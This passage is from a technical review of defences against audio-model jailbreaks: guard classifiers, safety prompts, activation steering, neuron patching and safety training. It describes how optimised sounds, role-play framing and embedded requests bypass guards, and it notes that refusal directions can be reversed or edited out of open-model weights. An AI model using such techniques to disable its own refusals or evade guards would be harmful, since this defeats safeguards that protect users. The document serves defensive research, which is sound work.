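VoiceShield's results closely reflect its training. It stops nearly all attacks that use known jailbreak wording, which resembles the malicious clips it was trained on. It misses more than half of the direct requests that draw unsafe answers, because these ask for something dangerous without trying to manipulate the system. It is also weak against harmful requests placed among harmless ones, as one would expect from averaging across a recording. Recordings with narrative framing are about as long, but their role-play wording runs throughout, so averaging should not dilute it.

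Feng and colleagues interpret the manner-of-speaking result as a sign that guards cover too little of the possible variation in speech. Language probably explains much of the result, since most recordings in that search were not in English, the only language VoiceShield supports. A multilingual guard might do much better, but language can't explain the small effect on edited waveforms, which were all in English.

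The safety prompt works in any language the model understands, and it reduced the success of every attack, but it also made models refuse harmless requests. The test had 200 requests, half of them harmless. Without a defence, there were 23 requests that all ten models answered, compared with only two when the prompt was used.

VoiceShield also blocked harmless requests far more often than in its own paper, where it flagged one safe clip in 647 in Ranjan and colleagues' test. The models answered 82.9% of harmless requests without the guard and 69.3% with it, so the guard stopped about one in six requests that they would otherwise have answered.

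Feng and colleagues describe VoiceShield as more precise than the safety prompt. VoiceShield lowered the mean attack success rate by 8.0 percentage points and added 13.6 points of refusals, while the prompt lowered it by 18.1 and added 29.0. Both works out to a reduction in attack success of about 0.6 points for each extra point of refusals. An operator choosing between them is therefore mostly deciding how strict to be, although different attacks get through each one, which matters if the operator is considering using both.

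### Five borrowed defences

JALMBench tests a wider set of five general-purpose defences on audio models. Some are safety prompts, and the others filter the model's answer. Peng and colleagues report "only a small improvement in average safety performance (11.3%)".

The 11.3 figure is most naturally read as the mean reduction in attack success rate across all five defences, in percentage points. It is not the attack success rate that remains, or the effect of the best defence, since the best prompt and the best filter each lowered the average rate by 18 to 20 percentage points. On this reading, the other three defences would average about 6 points each. It is unclear from the wording whether the figure is in percentage points or a relative reduction, so the results for the best prompt and filter are safer to rely on.

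Peng and colleagues also found that the prompts made the models noticeably less useful, which fits the rise in refusals that Feng and colleagues measured.

### Why blocking can save time

A guard adds a step, yet Feng and colleagues found that VoiceShield made some requests faster. When it blocks a request, the system returns a fixed refusal and the main model never runs. For the requests that all ten models rejected, VoiceShield took 0.136 seconds and blocked 46%. The main model needed 2.149 seconds for each of the rest, so the average time was

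$$0.136 + 0.54 \times 2.149 \approx 1.30 \text{ seconds}$$

compared with 2.15 seconds without a guard. Feng and colleagues give totals of 1.96 and 2.79 seconds, which include the time their judge took to grade the answers. A product would not normally have that step.

More generally, if the guard takes $g$ seconds, the main model takes $L$ and the guard blocks a share $b$ of requests, the guard saves time on average when

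$$g + (1-b)L < L \quad\text{or}\quad b > \frac{g}{L}$$

With these timings, the guard saves time overall only if it blocks more than 6% of requests. Harmful requests probably make up a far smaller share in most products, so VoiceShield would ordinarily add about a seventh of a second to each answer. The operator could hide much of this delay by starting the main model immediately and holding its answer until the guard finishes, but would lose most of the saving on blocked requests.

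The safety prompt saved time in a different way, by shortening the text. The average refusal fell from 78 tokens to 52. Answers also seemed to arrive 30% sooner, but that figure comes from only the two requests that all ten models still answered.

### Screening live conversation

All the tests so far give the guard a complete recording. In live conversation, running the guard only after the speaker finishes adds its whole running time to the pause before the reply. VoiceShield takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor, which few users would notice. AudioGuard takes 1.4 seconds, long enough to make a conversation awkward.

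In full-duplex systems, where the model can listen and speak at the same time, the guard may have no clear end of the request to wait for. The user can interrupt, and the model can start answering before the request is complete. The guard then has to judge part of an utterance, which may seem harmless because the word that makes the request dangerous comes last.

VoiceShield seems poorly suited to classifying speech before the user has finished talking. After two seconds, only 100 of its 1,500 vectors contain speech, and the rest are padding. Two of the seven malicious clips it missed were phrases shorter than two seconds. Training on unfinished utterances might help, but Ranjan and colleagues trained and tested it on whole clips.

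Frequent checks also multiply false alarms. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.15% of harmless audio, VoiceShield's rate in its own test, and checks a five-minute conversation once a second. If the 300 checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.9985^{300} \approx 0.36$$

Neighbouring checks cover much of the same audio, so their errors would tend to coincide and the true figure would be lower. A false-alarm rate that looks negligible for single recordings could still interrupt many harmless conversations. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce interruptions but give a harmful request more time to get through.

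Another option is to let the model begin its answer while a guard checks the text a few words ahead of the voice. The system can stop before the user hears the dangerous part, provided the guard recognises it from an incomplete answer. A longer buffer gives the guard more text to judge but makes the user wait longer.

How well any of this works is unknown. Feng and colleagues did not test full-duplex systems, and the papers on VoiceShield, SALMONN-Guard, OMNIGUARD and AudioGuard don't report how accuracy changes as the guard receives more of an utterance. An operator of a live voice product would have to measure that before relying on any of these guards.

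## Steering internal activations toward refusal

OMNIGUARD uses a model's internal vectors to decide whether to block a request. Activation steering changes those vectors while the model is answering to make refusal more likely. It does not alter the recording, and it does not require a second model or further training.

As the backbone processes a request, each layer produces a vector at every position in the sequence, with 4,096 numbers per vector in Qwen2-Audio. To find a useful change, a researcher runs two contrasting sets of inputs through the model, averages the activations of each set at a given layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

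$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_2$$

The researcher then adds this vector to the activations as the model generates its answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two harmless requests produce (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives

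$$v = (5, 2) - (2, 3) = (3, -1)$$

Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds the second by more than 2. It refuses both harmful requests, where the excess is 3, and answers both harmless ones, where it is −1. A disguised harmful request at (3, 2) gets an answer, because its excess is only 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, steering moves it to

$$(3, 2) + 0.5 \times (3, -1) = (4.5, 1.5)$$

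The excess is now 3, so the model refuses.

The same addition raises the excess by 2 for every input. The two harmless requests rise from −1 to 1, and the model still answers them, but a harmless request on a sensitive subject, at (2.5, 2), rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the model refuses it. With $\alpha = 1$ the increase is 4, and the model refuses all three requests.

The order of subtraction matters too. Harmless minus harmful gives (−3, 1), which moves even the openly harmful request from (4, 1) to (2.5, 1.5). Its excess falls to 1, so the model answers it.

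In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a direction in the activations of 13 open text chat models by subtracting the average activation for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. When they added this direction at one layer, the models refused harmless instructions, including one to list the health benefits of yoga. When they removed it from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions.

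### Vectors computed from speech

Lin and colleagues tried this kind of steering on audio models before they developed SARSteer. They built one vector, which they called harmful-to-safe, by subtracting the average activation for 100 harmful spoken requests from the average for 100 safe ones. They built another from harmful requests alone, subtracting the average for those the model answered from the average for those it refused. The table gives results for 250 harmful spoken requests, with SARSteer for comparison.

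| Model | Attack success, no defence | Harmful-to-safe vector | Answered-to-refused vector | SARSteer | Balanced refusal rate, no defence | Balanced refusal rate, SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 84.0% | 90.8% | 10.8% | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 72.4% | 30.7% | 10.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.0% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 31.2% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.2% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 5.2% | 95.3% | 94.0% |
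| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 34.0% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 30.0% | 71.4% | 69.2% |

Both vectors made Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio less safe. The pattern was similar on three other test sets. The one clear exception was on AJailBench, a set of altered recordings, where the harmful-to-safe vector lowered attack success on Qwen2-Audio from 48.8% to 38.5%. These figures may not be comparable, because 48.76% corresponds to 729 of the benchmark's 1,495 recordings, while the defended models were tested on a sample of 200.

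Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to how these models represent speech. They plotted the activations in two dimensions using t-SNE. For typed requests to Qwen2-Audio, the harmful and safe points overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle ones. For spoken requests, the two groups were separate from the early layers onward. Lin and colleagues conclude that harmful and safe speech share no region through which steering could move a request, so the steering vectors become noise.

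A t-SNE plot is fair evidence that the model's activations for harmful and safe speech differ, but because such maps distort distances, it cannot show how wide the gap is or whether shifting activations in a straight line across it would work. It is also not clear that separation would hinder steering, since typed requests separate in the middle layers too, and steering works on text. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of steering methods for text models, suggests that vectors made by subtracting one set's average activation from the other's should work best when the two sets are easiest to separate.

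Lin and colleagues also use centred kernel alignment, which scores how similar two sets of activations are. Harmful and safe text scored 0.67, while harmful and safe speech scored 0.06. But this measure subtracts each set's average before comparing them, so it ignores the difference between the averages, which is the steering vector. The low score for speech means that the harmful recordings do not relate to one another in the way their safe counterparts do, but it provides little evidence about whether the vector points in a useful direction.

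A simpler explanation is that the harmful-to-safe vector has the wrong sign for producing refusals. Arditi and colleagues produce them by adding harmful minus harmless, whereas Lin and colleagues add safe minus harmful. As in the two-number example, this should make a harmful request look harmless to the model, which then answers it. The results fit this explanation better than noise, since the vector raised attack success on all five models in the table, including from 7.2% to 62.8% on Qwen3-Omni. Reversing the sign would be an easy way to check, but Lin and colleagues do not report such a test.

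The sign cannot explain the other vector's effect, since that vector points from answers toward refusals and still made four of the five models less safe. Models refuse some subjects more readily than others, so the requests they answered and refused probably differed in subject. The vector may have encoded that difference along with refusal. Nobody has tested this, and Lin and colleagues' explanation could still be right for this vector.

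### SARSteer

Lin and colleagues' solution is to take the steering vector from text. They play each of 100 harmful spoken requests to the model twice, once with its ordinary typed instruction and once with "I cannot assist with that." added to the instruction. The difference between the average activations is the refusal vector:

$$\hat{v} = \mu_{\text{with refusal text}} - \mu_{\text{without}}$$

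Each recording appears in both averages, so differences between recordings largely cancel out.

This vector may also disturb harmless requests. To limit that, Lin and colleagues collect activations for 100 safe spoken requests and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They put the top 10 directions in the columns of a matrix $U$ and remove from the refusal vector everything that lies along them:

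$$\hat{v}_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,\hat{v}$$

During generation they add what remains, with $\alpha = 0.1$, at each layer and each new token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{v}_\perp$$

In the two-number example, the harmless requests at (1, 2) and (3, 4) differ along the direction (1, 1). The steering vector (3, −1) is the sum of (1, 1) and a perpendicular part, (2, −2). Removing the (1, 1) part leaves (2, −2). Adding (2, −2) pushes activations toward refusal as strongly as before, because it still raises the excess of the first number over the second by 4, but it no longer moves them along the direction in which the harmless requests differ.

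The push is also as strong for harmless requests as for harmful ones, so the removal alone does not explain why SARSteer would spare them. Lin and colleagues argue that it does because the model's tendency to refuse changes by about

$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\, w^\top \hat{v}_\perp$$

where $w$ describes which changes in the activation affect refusal for a particular request. They say that for ordinary harmless requests $w$ lies in the removed directions, which makes $\Delta s$ close to zero. Their reason is that the activations of harmless requests lie there. But where an activation lies and which changes it is sensitive to are separate matters.

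SARSteer's own measurements also cast doubt on the premise that harmless activations lie in the removed directions. If they did, their dot product with $\hat{v}_\perp$ would be near zero, but it averaged −651, with a standard deviation of only 63. For harmful requests it averaged −552. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but it does not show that steering affects them differently, because SARSteer adds the same vector to both. The case for SARSteer therefore depends on its test results.

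### What SARSteer achieves

On Qwen2-Audio, SARSteer reduced attack success from 51.6% to 10.8%. Over five random seeds, attack success averaged 11.6%, compared with 53.1% without the defence. A safety prompt called FSD reduced it almost as much, to 12.0%, but lowered the balanced refusal rate to 63.2%, while SARSteer raised that rate to 80.0%.

On Kimi-Audio, much of the gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests. The undefended model gave few unsafe answers but had a balanced rate of only 61.4%, so it was probably refusing a large share of harmless requests. The steered model's balanced rate of 88.8% is possible only if it refused at most 22.4% of them. A drop in refusals is odd for a vector meant to produce them, and Lin and colleagues do not explain it.

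SARSteer helped the three newer models less, lowering attack success by 10.8 percentage points on Qwen2.5-Omni, 4.0 on Voxtral-Mini and 2.0 on Qwen3-Omni, which had little room to improve. It also lowered the share of harmful requests refused from 43.2% to 39.2% on Voxtral-Mini and from 91.6% to 89.6% on Qwen3-Omni, as calculated from the balanced rates and the reported refusals of harmless requests. These drops are small and may be due to chance, but steering toward refusal should not lower refusals. On a sixth model, MiDashengLM, attack success fell from 12.8% to zero, but the model then refused harmful requests only 6.4 percentage points more often than harmless ones.

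SARSteer's main advantage on the newer models is that it rarely makes them refuse harmless requests. The three models refused at most 1.6% of these requests with SARSteer, while AdaShield, a safety prompt, raised the rate to about 55%. However, AdaShield protected Voxtral-Mini much better, with 2.4% of attacks succeeding compared with 30.0% under SARSteer.

The attack success rates are probably somewhat too high throughout. When people checked 500 of the answers, they disagreed with the automated judge on 46. In 43 of those, the judge had called a safe answer unsafe when the model had refused and then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested a legitimate alternative.

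The refusal rates for harmless requests may underestimate those in real use, because they were measured on clean synthetic speech. In *AOR-Bench*, background sound makes harmful-sounding speech harmless, as when someone shouts during a game or an emergency. Without any added defence, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of those recordings, compared with 1.0% of the harmless requests that Lin and colleagues used. SARSteer learns its safe directions from the easier kind of request, and it might increase refusals of recordings like those in *AOR-Bench*.

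### Which parts of SARSteer matter

Lin and colleagues tested a version that does not remove the safe directions from the refusal vector. It stopped about as many harmful answers as the full method but had a lower balanced refusal rate, which suggests that removing those directions reduces over-refusal. Removing 5 directions worked nearly as well as removing 45, and 10 sample requests worked nearly as well as 100. The strength $\alpha$ affected both safety and over-refusal much more than either of these numbers did.

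Another version was meant to test whether principal component analysis is necessary. It calculates the projection of the average safe activation $\bar{h}$ onto the refusal vector, then subtracts that projection from the refusal vector. Written out, the new vector is

$$\hat{v} - \frac{\bar{h}\cdot\hat{v}}{\|\hat{v}\|^2}\,\hat{v} = \left(1 - \frac{\bar{h}\cdot\hat{v}}{\|\hat{v}\|^2}\right)\hat{v}$$

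The vector in this version is the original multiplied by a number. It can be longer, shorter or reversed, but it lies along the same line, so no safe direction has been removed. This version stopped far fewer harmful answers, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that principal component analysis is essential. The result is better evidence that steering depends on the vector's strength and sign.

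Another comparison replaced principal component analysis with singular value decomposition, a related method that does not subtract the average first. On Qwen2-Audio, this gave an attack success rate of 12.4% and a balanced rate of 81.2%, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters. A nonlinear version of principal component analysis made the model produce meaningless text.

The wording of the refusal text matters more. On Kimi-Audio, replacing the short sentence with a long safety instruction adapted from AdaShield cut attack success to 1.2% but lowered the balanced rate from 88.8% to 69.2%. Using four sample refusals instead left attack success at 16.4%, slightly above the 15.6% with no defence. A developer would need to test several wordings on each model.

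### Repairing the neurons an attack disturbs

SARSteer pushes every request toward refusal. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) instead try to undo the effect of an optimised sound on the model's neurons, the individual units whose outputs make up an activation. They suppose that such an attack works through a limited number of neurons unusually sensitive to noise.

To find them, they compare each neuron's output on the attacked recording with its output on the original. For neuron $i$ and a sequence of $L$ positions, the sensitivity is

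$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\left|A_i(x_n+\delta_n) - A_i(x_n)\right|$$

They select the most sensitive neurons, from 0.1% to 20% of the total, and try three changes. Patching replaces each selected neuron's output with its value on the original recording, pruning sets it to zero, and the third change adds 1 to it. They apply these changes in either the audio encoder or the backbone.

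Djanibekov and colleagues defend against an attack that succeeded 79.5% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% on LLaMA-Omni, although both models resisted all the unaltered recordings. They report that patching stopped up to 99% of attacks on Qwen2-Audio with negligible loss of quality.

However, the protection result used values patched in from the true original recording, which a defender never has, while the quality result used a noise-reduction tool's approximation of that recording. A defender who had the original would not need patching, because the model already refuses the clean requests. A deployed version would have to rely on the noise-reduction tool, which on its own stopped 99.2% of the attacks.

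In practice, then, patching might help mainly by preserving quality. The table shows results for Qwen2-Audio on ordinary recordings.

| Change | Words transcribed wrongly | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 6.77 |
| Noise reduction alone | 3.40% | 6.28 |
| Weakest added noise | 7.25% | 5.96 |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 2.86% | 6.41 |
| Patching 5% of backbone neurons | 3.15% | 6.80 |
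| Adding 1 to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 85.93% | 5.97 |

Patching activations in the backbone preserved the answer quality that noise reduction alone lost, although transcription errors still rose by about a fifth. It would be a clear improvement on noise reduction if it also stopped as many attacks when it used denoised audio, but Djanibekov and colleagues do not report whether it does. They also optimised the attacks against the undefended model, so the results don't show how well patching would work against an attacker who prepares for it.

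Like a purifier, SPIRIT's patching can't help with harmful words in clean speech, whereas SARSteer can.

### Reusing refusal directions from text

SARSteer still needs harmful and safe recordings to build its vector. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, ask whether a direction computed only from typed requests can protect a model that receives other kinds of input. They tested images and video, not audio.

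The steering direction is the average activation for refused text requests minus the average for accepted ones, as in Arditi and colleagues' work, scaled to length 1. In most layers of three vision models, steering with this direction made the models refuse more unsafe images than safe ones. But at some layers the refusal rates hardly differed, and at one layer of Gemma 3 the steered model refused 96.4% of safe images.

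D'Incà and colleagues traced this to a general effect of images. Activations for safe and unsafe images both pointed along the refusal direction. They estimated the shared component by averaging the model's activations on randomly coloured images. After they subtracted that average, activations for unsafe images moved toward those for refused text requests, and activations for safe images moved toward those for accepted ones.

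Their full method, MARS, uses the corrected activation $h_c$ to decide when and how far to steer. If $h_c$ has a positive component along the refusal direction $\hat{d}$, MARS moves the activation along $\hat{d}$ by

$$r = \min\left(\|h_c - \mu_{\text{accept}}\|,\ \|h_c - \mu_{\text{refuse}}\|\right)$$

This is the distance to the nearer of the two text averages, after the same correction. If the component is negative, MARS leaves the activation unchanged. Suppose the averages are at (−4, 0) for accepted requests and (4, 0) for refused ones, and $\hat{d}$ is (1, 0). An activation at (1, 0) moves 3 units to (4, 0). An activation at (−1, 0) does not move.

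This removes the main weakness of a fixed vector, which pushes every request equally. But the step doesn't shrink near the boundary. An activation at (0.1, 0) would move 3.9 units even though the model barely treats it as unsafe. A small error in the correction could therefore turn a harmless request into a firm refusal.

D'Incà and colleagues report that MARS raised refusals of video jailbreaks on Qwen3-VL by 59.4%, without using unsafe images or videos for training. The result makes it more plausible that text directions could work for speech, and casts doubt on the idea that a difference in representation rules out direct transfer. An audio version would need a neutral input to replace the coloured images. Silence or noise might capture the general effect of sound, but not the effect of a voice. Meaningless speech might work better, and would be easy to try.

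### Whether refusal lies along one direction

All these methods that add a refusal vector depend on a single direction controlling refusal well enough. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested this on two text models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They steered with one, two, three or five directions at once and looked for the smallest number that gave reliable control. They required that adding the directions produce refusals, that removing them prevent refusals, and that the answers remain coherent.

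One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and adding more helped little, which agrees with Arditi and colleagues. On Qwen2.5-3B, three ways of computing the direction gave different directions that worked about equally well, so more than one direction can work. On Llama-3.1-8B, two of the methods worked, but principal component analysis did not. This may be because it subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts before looking for directions, which is the vector that Arditi and colleagues use.

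Refusals for other reasons were much harder to control. Wang and colleagues collected pairs of answers to harmless questions, one refusing and one helpful, and computed directions from the difference. Even five directions did not give reliable control. Removing them did not stop Llama-3.1-8B from refusing, and it made Qwen2.5-3B's answers incoherent. The directions for refusing harmful requests also did little to stop a model from refusing when it was instructed to refuse everything.

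This matters for SARSteer because its vector comes from adding a refusal sentence to the same request, which resembles the contrast between refusing and helpful answers more than the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. SARSteer may therefore push the model toward refusal in general rather than toward treating the request as harmful, which could help explain why its effect varies so much between models. The comparison is only suggestive, because Wang and colleagues studied small text models with 50 test requests per setting, and the clearest failures came from removing directions, which SARSteer never does to the model's activations.

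### Side effects on other behaviour

A direction that affects refusal can affect other behaviour too. Siu and colleagues steered three text models and measured the change in nine areas, including bias, reasoning, moral judgement and social behaviours such as flattery. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Social behaviours changed most, with some scores worsening by up to 76%. Steering that affected refusal also lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%.

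These figures do not apply directly to defences, because Siu and colleagues removed refusal rather than adding it. They say they did not test adding it because earlier studies had found that this makes models refuse everything, and because the unsteered models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, which left little to improve. SARSteer is evidence against the first reason, at least for audio, since weaker steering can reduce harmful answers without blanket refusal. However, SARSteer makes a small addition at every layer, so its strength isn't directly comparable with that of a single large addition at one layer.

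There is little evidence on side effects in audio models. On AirBench, SARSteer raised the average quality of answers from 7.43 to 7.53 out of 10 on Qwen2-Audio and lowered it from 7.20 to 7.10 on Kimi-Audio. The benchmark covers speech, music and other sounds, so steering evidently does little damage to general listening ability. But AirBench doesn't measure flattery, bias or moral judgement, where the work of Siu and colleagues gives reason to expect problems.

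Steering only when a request looks relevant can reduce side effects. Siu and colleagues tested a method that compares each prompt's activations with a reference vector and steers only if the two are similar enough. When they used it to remove refusal, it worked as well as their strongest setting, with much smaller side effects. It did worse on bias, where ordinary prompts resembled the relevant ones and triggered steering too often. Harmless spoken requests that resemble harmful ones could cause the same problem. A developer willing to train the model can have it learn when to intervene.

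### Who can steer a model

Only a model's developer or someone running an open model can steer it, so a company that rents a model cannot use SARSteer, SPIRIT or MARS unless the firm running it applies them. Outside researchers cannot test these methods on closed models, so all the results above come from open ones.

For those with access, the computation required varies considerably. SARSteer took 266 seconds to prepare on Qwen2-Audio and then adds one stored vector per layer for each new token, which takes very little computation. SPIRIT triples the computation needed to run the model, and noise reduction adds more.

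Steering protects a hosted service better than an open model. Users of a service can't access the activations, but someone who downloads an open model can run it without the steering vector. Arditi and colleagues found that they could permanently disable refusal in open text models by editing the weights, with little effect on most other abilities.

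## Training internal representations for safety

A steering vector protects a model only while someone adds it to the model's activations. Training can build the protection into the weights, but the model then has to learn which requests to refuse. Feng and colleagues object that training defences need a lot of computation and data. Several recent methods reduce the computation with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each large weight matrix fixed and learns a correction to it, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, thin matrices of width 16 reduce the number of trained entries from about 16.8 million to 131,072.

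### Moving harmful requests away from harmless ones

In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) train models with a method called RRS, which acts on the last layer's vector $v$ just before the model writes its first word. In the Qwen audio models, refusals usually open with "I", as in "I'm sorry". The score for that word is the dot product of $v$ with a fixed set of weights $w$, so changing $v$ can make a refusal more or less likely.

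The training set has 700 harmful spoken questions and 700 harmless near-copies, which GPT-4-Turbo wrote by changing a few words. In one pair, the harmful question is how to teach a dog to kill cats, and the harmless one is how to teach it to befriend them. Yang and colleagues run the harmful questions with an added instruction to refuse, run the harmless ones without it, and take the average difference $\Delta$ between the two sets of vectors. They keep the coordinates $p$ with the largest $w_p \Delta_p$ and set the rest to zero. With $w = (2, -1)$ and $\Delta = (0.5, 0.3)$, the products are 1.0 and −0.3, so the safety vector $\Delta^s$ is (0.5, 0).

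Each question then gets a target, computed from its original vector $V_0$:

$$V_{\text{target}} = \begin{cases} V_0 + \Delta^s & \text{if the question is harmful} \\ V_0 - \Delta^s & \text{if it is harmless} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the targets raise the score for "I" by 1 on harmful questions and lower it by 1 on harmless ones. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to bring the model's vectors close to the targets without moving far from the original weights $\theta_0$:

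$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{d} \|V_\theta(d) - V_{\text{target}}(d)\|^2 + \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

RRS differs from a fixed steering vector in that it pushes the two groups in opposite directions, so the model has to learn to tell them apart. Training took about 35 minutes on two data-centre GPUs, so the objection about compute hardly applies here.

The table shows results for spoken harmful questions with a short typed instruction. The comparison method uses the same pairs but trains the model only on the first word of its answer.

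| Model | Unsafe answers, before | RRS | First-word training | Harmless refused, before | RRS | First-word training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

RRS made all three models refuse harmless questions slightly more often, by 0.88 percentage points on average. Luo and colleagues say RRS reduces over-refusal, but that is true only in comparison with other kinds of training.

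The near-copies helped limit refusals of harmless questions. When Yang and colleagues replaced them with unrelated harmless questions, first-word training made Qwen-Audio refuse 18.1% of harmless questions, compared with 7.8% with the near-copies. Training on complete safe answers instead raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of unsafe answers from 10.0% to 34.0%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a lack of safety data suited to audio models.

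The refusal rates are low partly because the questions are easy. Qwen2-Audio refused 1.3% of them before training, but in Liao and colleagues' tests it refused 36.8% of XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous. RRS also lowered Qwen-Audio's score for spoken conversation from 6.03 to 5.43 out of 10, though the other two models lost less than 0.1. Yang and colleagues designed RRS for plain harmful questions, not jailbreaks, and it did little against jailbreaks in a later comparison.

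### Training on attacked recordings

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is still learning. Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, applied it to two speech models built on FLAN-T5, an older family of language models. For each harmful recording $x$, the training program first searches for a faint added signal $\delta$ that makes the current model comply. It then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses the altered recording:

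$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{comply}}\big), \qquad \min_{\theta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\, y_{\text{refuse}}\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the desired answer. As the model improves, the search has to find new weaknesses. Rounds of this training alternate with rounds of ordinary question answering so that the model stays helpful. Training the larger model used 4 hours of harmful speech and 150 hours of harmless speech, all synthetic.

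The table gives the share of safe answers to harmful questions. The attack is white-box and targets each model after its training.

| Model and training | Safe, no attack | Safe, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, no safety training | 59.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 billion, ordinary safety training | 97.0% | 48.5% |
| 3 billion, adversarial training | 100.0% | 71.2% |
| 800 million, ordinary safety training | 90.7% or below | 7.6% |
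| 800 million, adversarial training | 90.7% or below | 33.3% |

Without an attack, the smaller model's exact figures were 85.3% after ordinary safety training and 90.7% after adversarial training.

Alexos and colleagues report a relative improvement of 45% to 300% under attack. The smaller model had the largest relative gain but still gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the questions. The test had only 66 questions, so the larger model's gain amounts to 15 more safe answers. The automated judge also detected only 65% of the answers that people had labelled unsafe. If it missed the same share here and flagged no safe answers as unsafe, the larger model's true safe rate would be about 56%, not 71.2%.

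The results depended heavily on the mix of training data. When the larger adversarially trained model was trained on about a sixth as many harmless examples, it gave safe answers only 18.2% of the time under attack, far less often than a model with ordinary safety training. Alexos and colleagues do not report how often the trained models refuse harmless questions, and they did not test reworded or persuasive requests. They did attack the finished model with full knowledge of its weights, which is a harder test than most audio defences have faced.

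### Safety training without harmful recordings

Collecting harmful audio is expensive, and each new kind of input would need its own collection. *SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses text to search for vectors that the model treats as if they had come from its audio encoder, so it doesn't need to produce any sound.

Take a typed request about forging a passport. A language model extracts the harmful phrase, and the rest becomes a typed question about "this activity". The search starts from the encoder's output for a silent recording, $E$, and adjusts $E$ while the model stays frozen. It stops when the model, asked what the audio contains, describes passport forgery. With $x_k$ for a question about the audio, $y_k$ for the desired description and $P$ for the projector, the search minimises

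$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\log \Pr\big(y_k \mid x_k, P(E)\big)$$

One of the two questions is about the content and the other is about the style, which adds variety. The developer then trains the model to answer the typed question safely when it comes with $E$. On Qwen2-Audio, each search took about 12 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so the searches for the 3,000 training examples would take about ten hours.

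Lu and colleagues compared SEA with text-only safety training. They tried supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce a safe answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers while a frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen2-Audio and a general score for speech.

| Training | Typed in full | Spoken in full | Harmful phrase spoken, rest typed | Same, with noise first | Speech score |
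|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 7.7% | 24.1% | 34.3% | 5.47 |
| Text, supervised | 5.1% | 4.8% | 21.4% | 16.5% | 5.58 |
| SEA, supervised | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 4.87 |
| Text, DPO | 6.6% | 4.9% | 18.9% | 35.6% | 5.58 |
| SEA, DPO | 7.7% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 5.57 |

Text training also made the model somewhat safer when requests were spoken in full, as one would expect if safety carries over between closely matched representations. SEA's large advantage is on split requests, which have the same form as its training examples. On fully spoken requests, SEA with DPO did only slightly better than text training (4.6% compared with 4.9%). Supervised training protected the model more but lowered its speech score, so Lu and colleagues recommend DPO. They did not measure refusals of harmless requests or test optimised sound.

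### Preference training that includes the voice

SEA's preference pairs differ only in the written answers, so they can't teach the model when a tone of voice should change its response. Luo and colleagues propose "audio-aware alignment" to fill this gap. It would extend reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. The reward model would also receive the audio and penalise harmful meaning and manipulative acoustic patterns.

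Using a reward model to penalise acoustic patterns remains a proposal with no results. A reward model scores answers, and the language model cannot control how a user speaks, so the reward model would have to penalise compliance when the pattern is present. That would be right for optimised noise, but an angry user asking how to cancel a contract should get the same answer as a calm one. A child asking how to use a power drill should get a different answer from an adult. The training data would have to show when the voice should affect the answer and when it shouldn't, and people comparing answers would need to listen to the recordings, not just read transcripts.

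### Learning how far to steer

*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniSteer, a method for models that accept text, images, audio and video. OmniSteer keeps the model's weights frozen and trains small networks that set how strongly to steer the model on each request.

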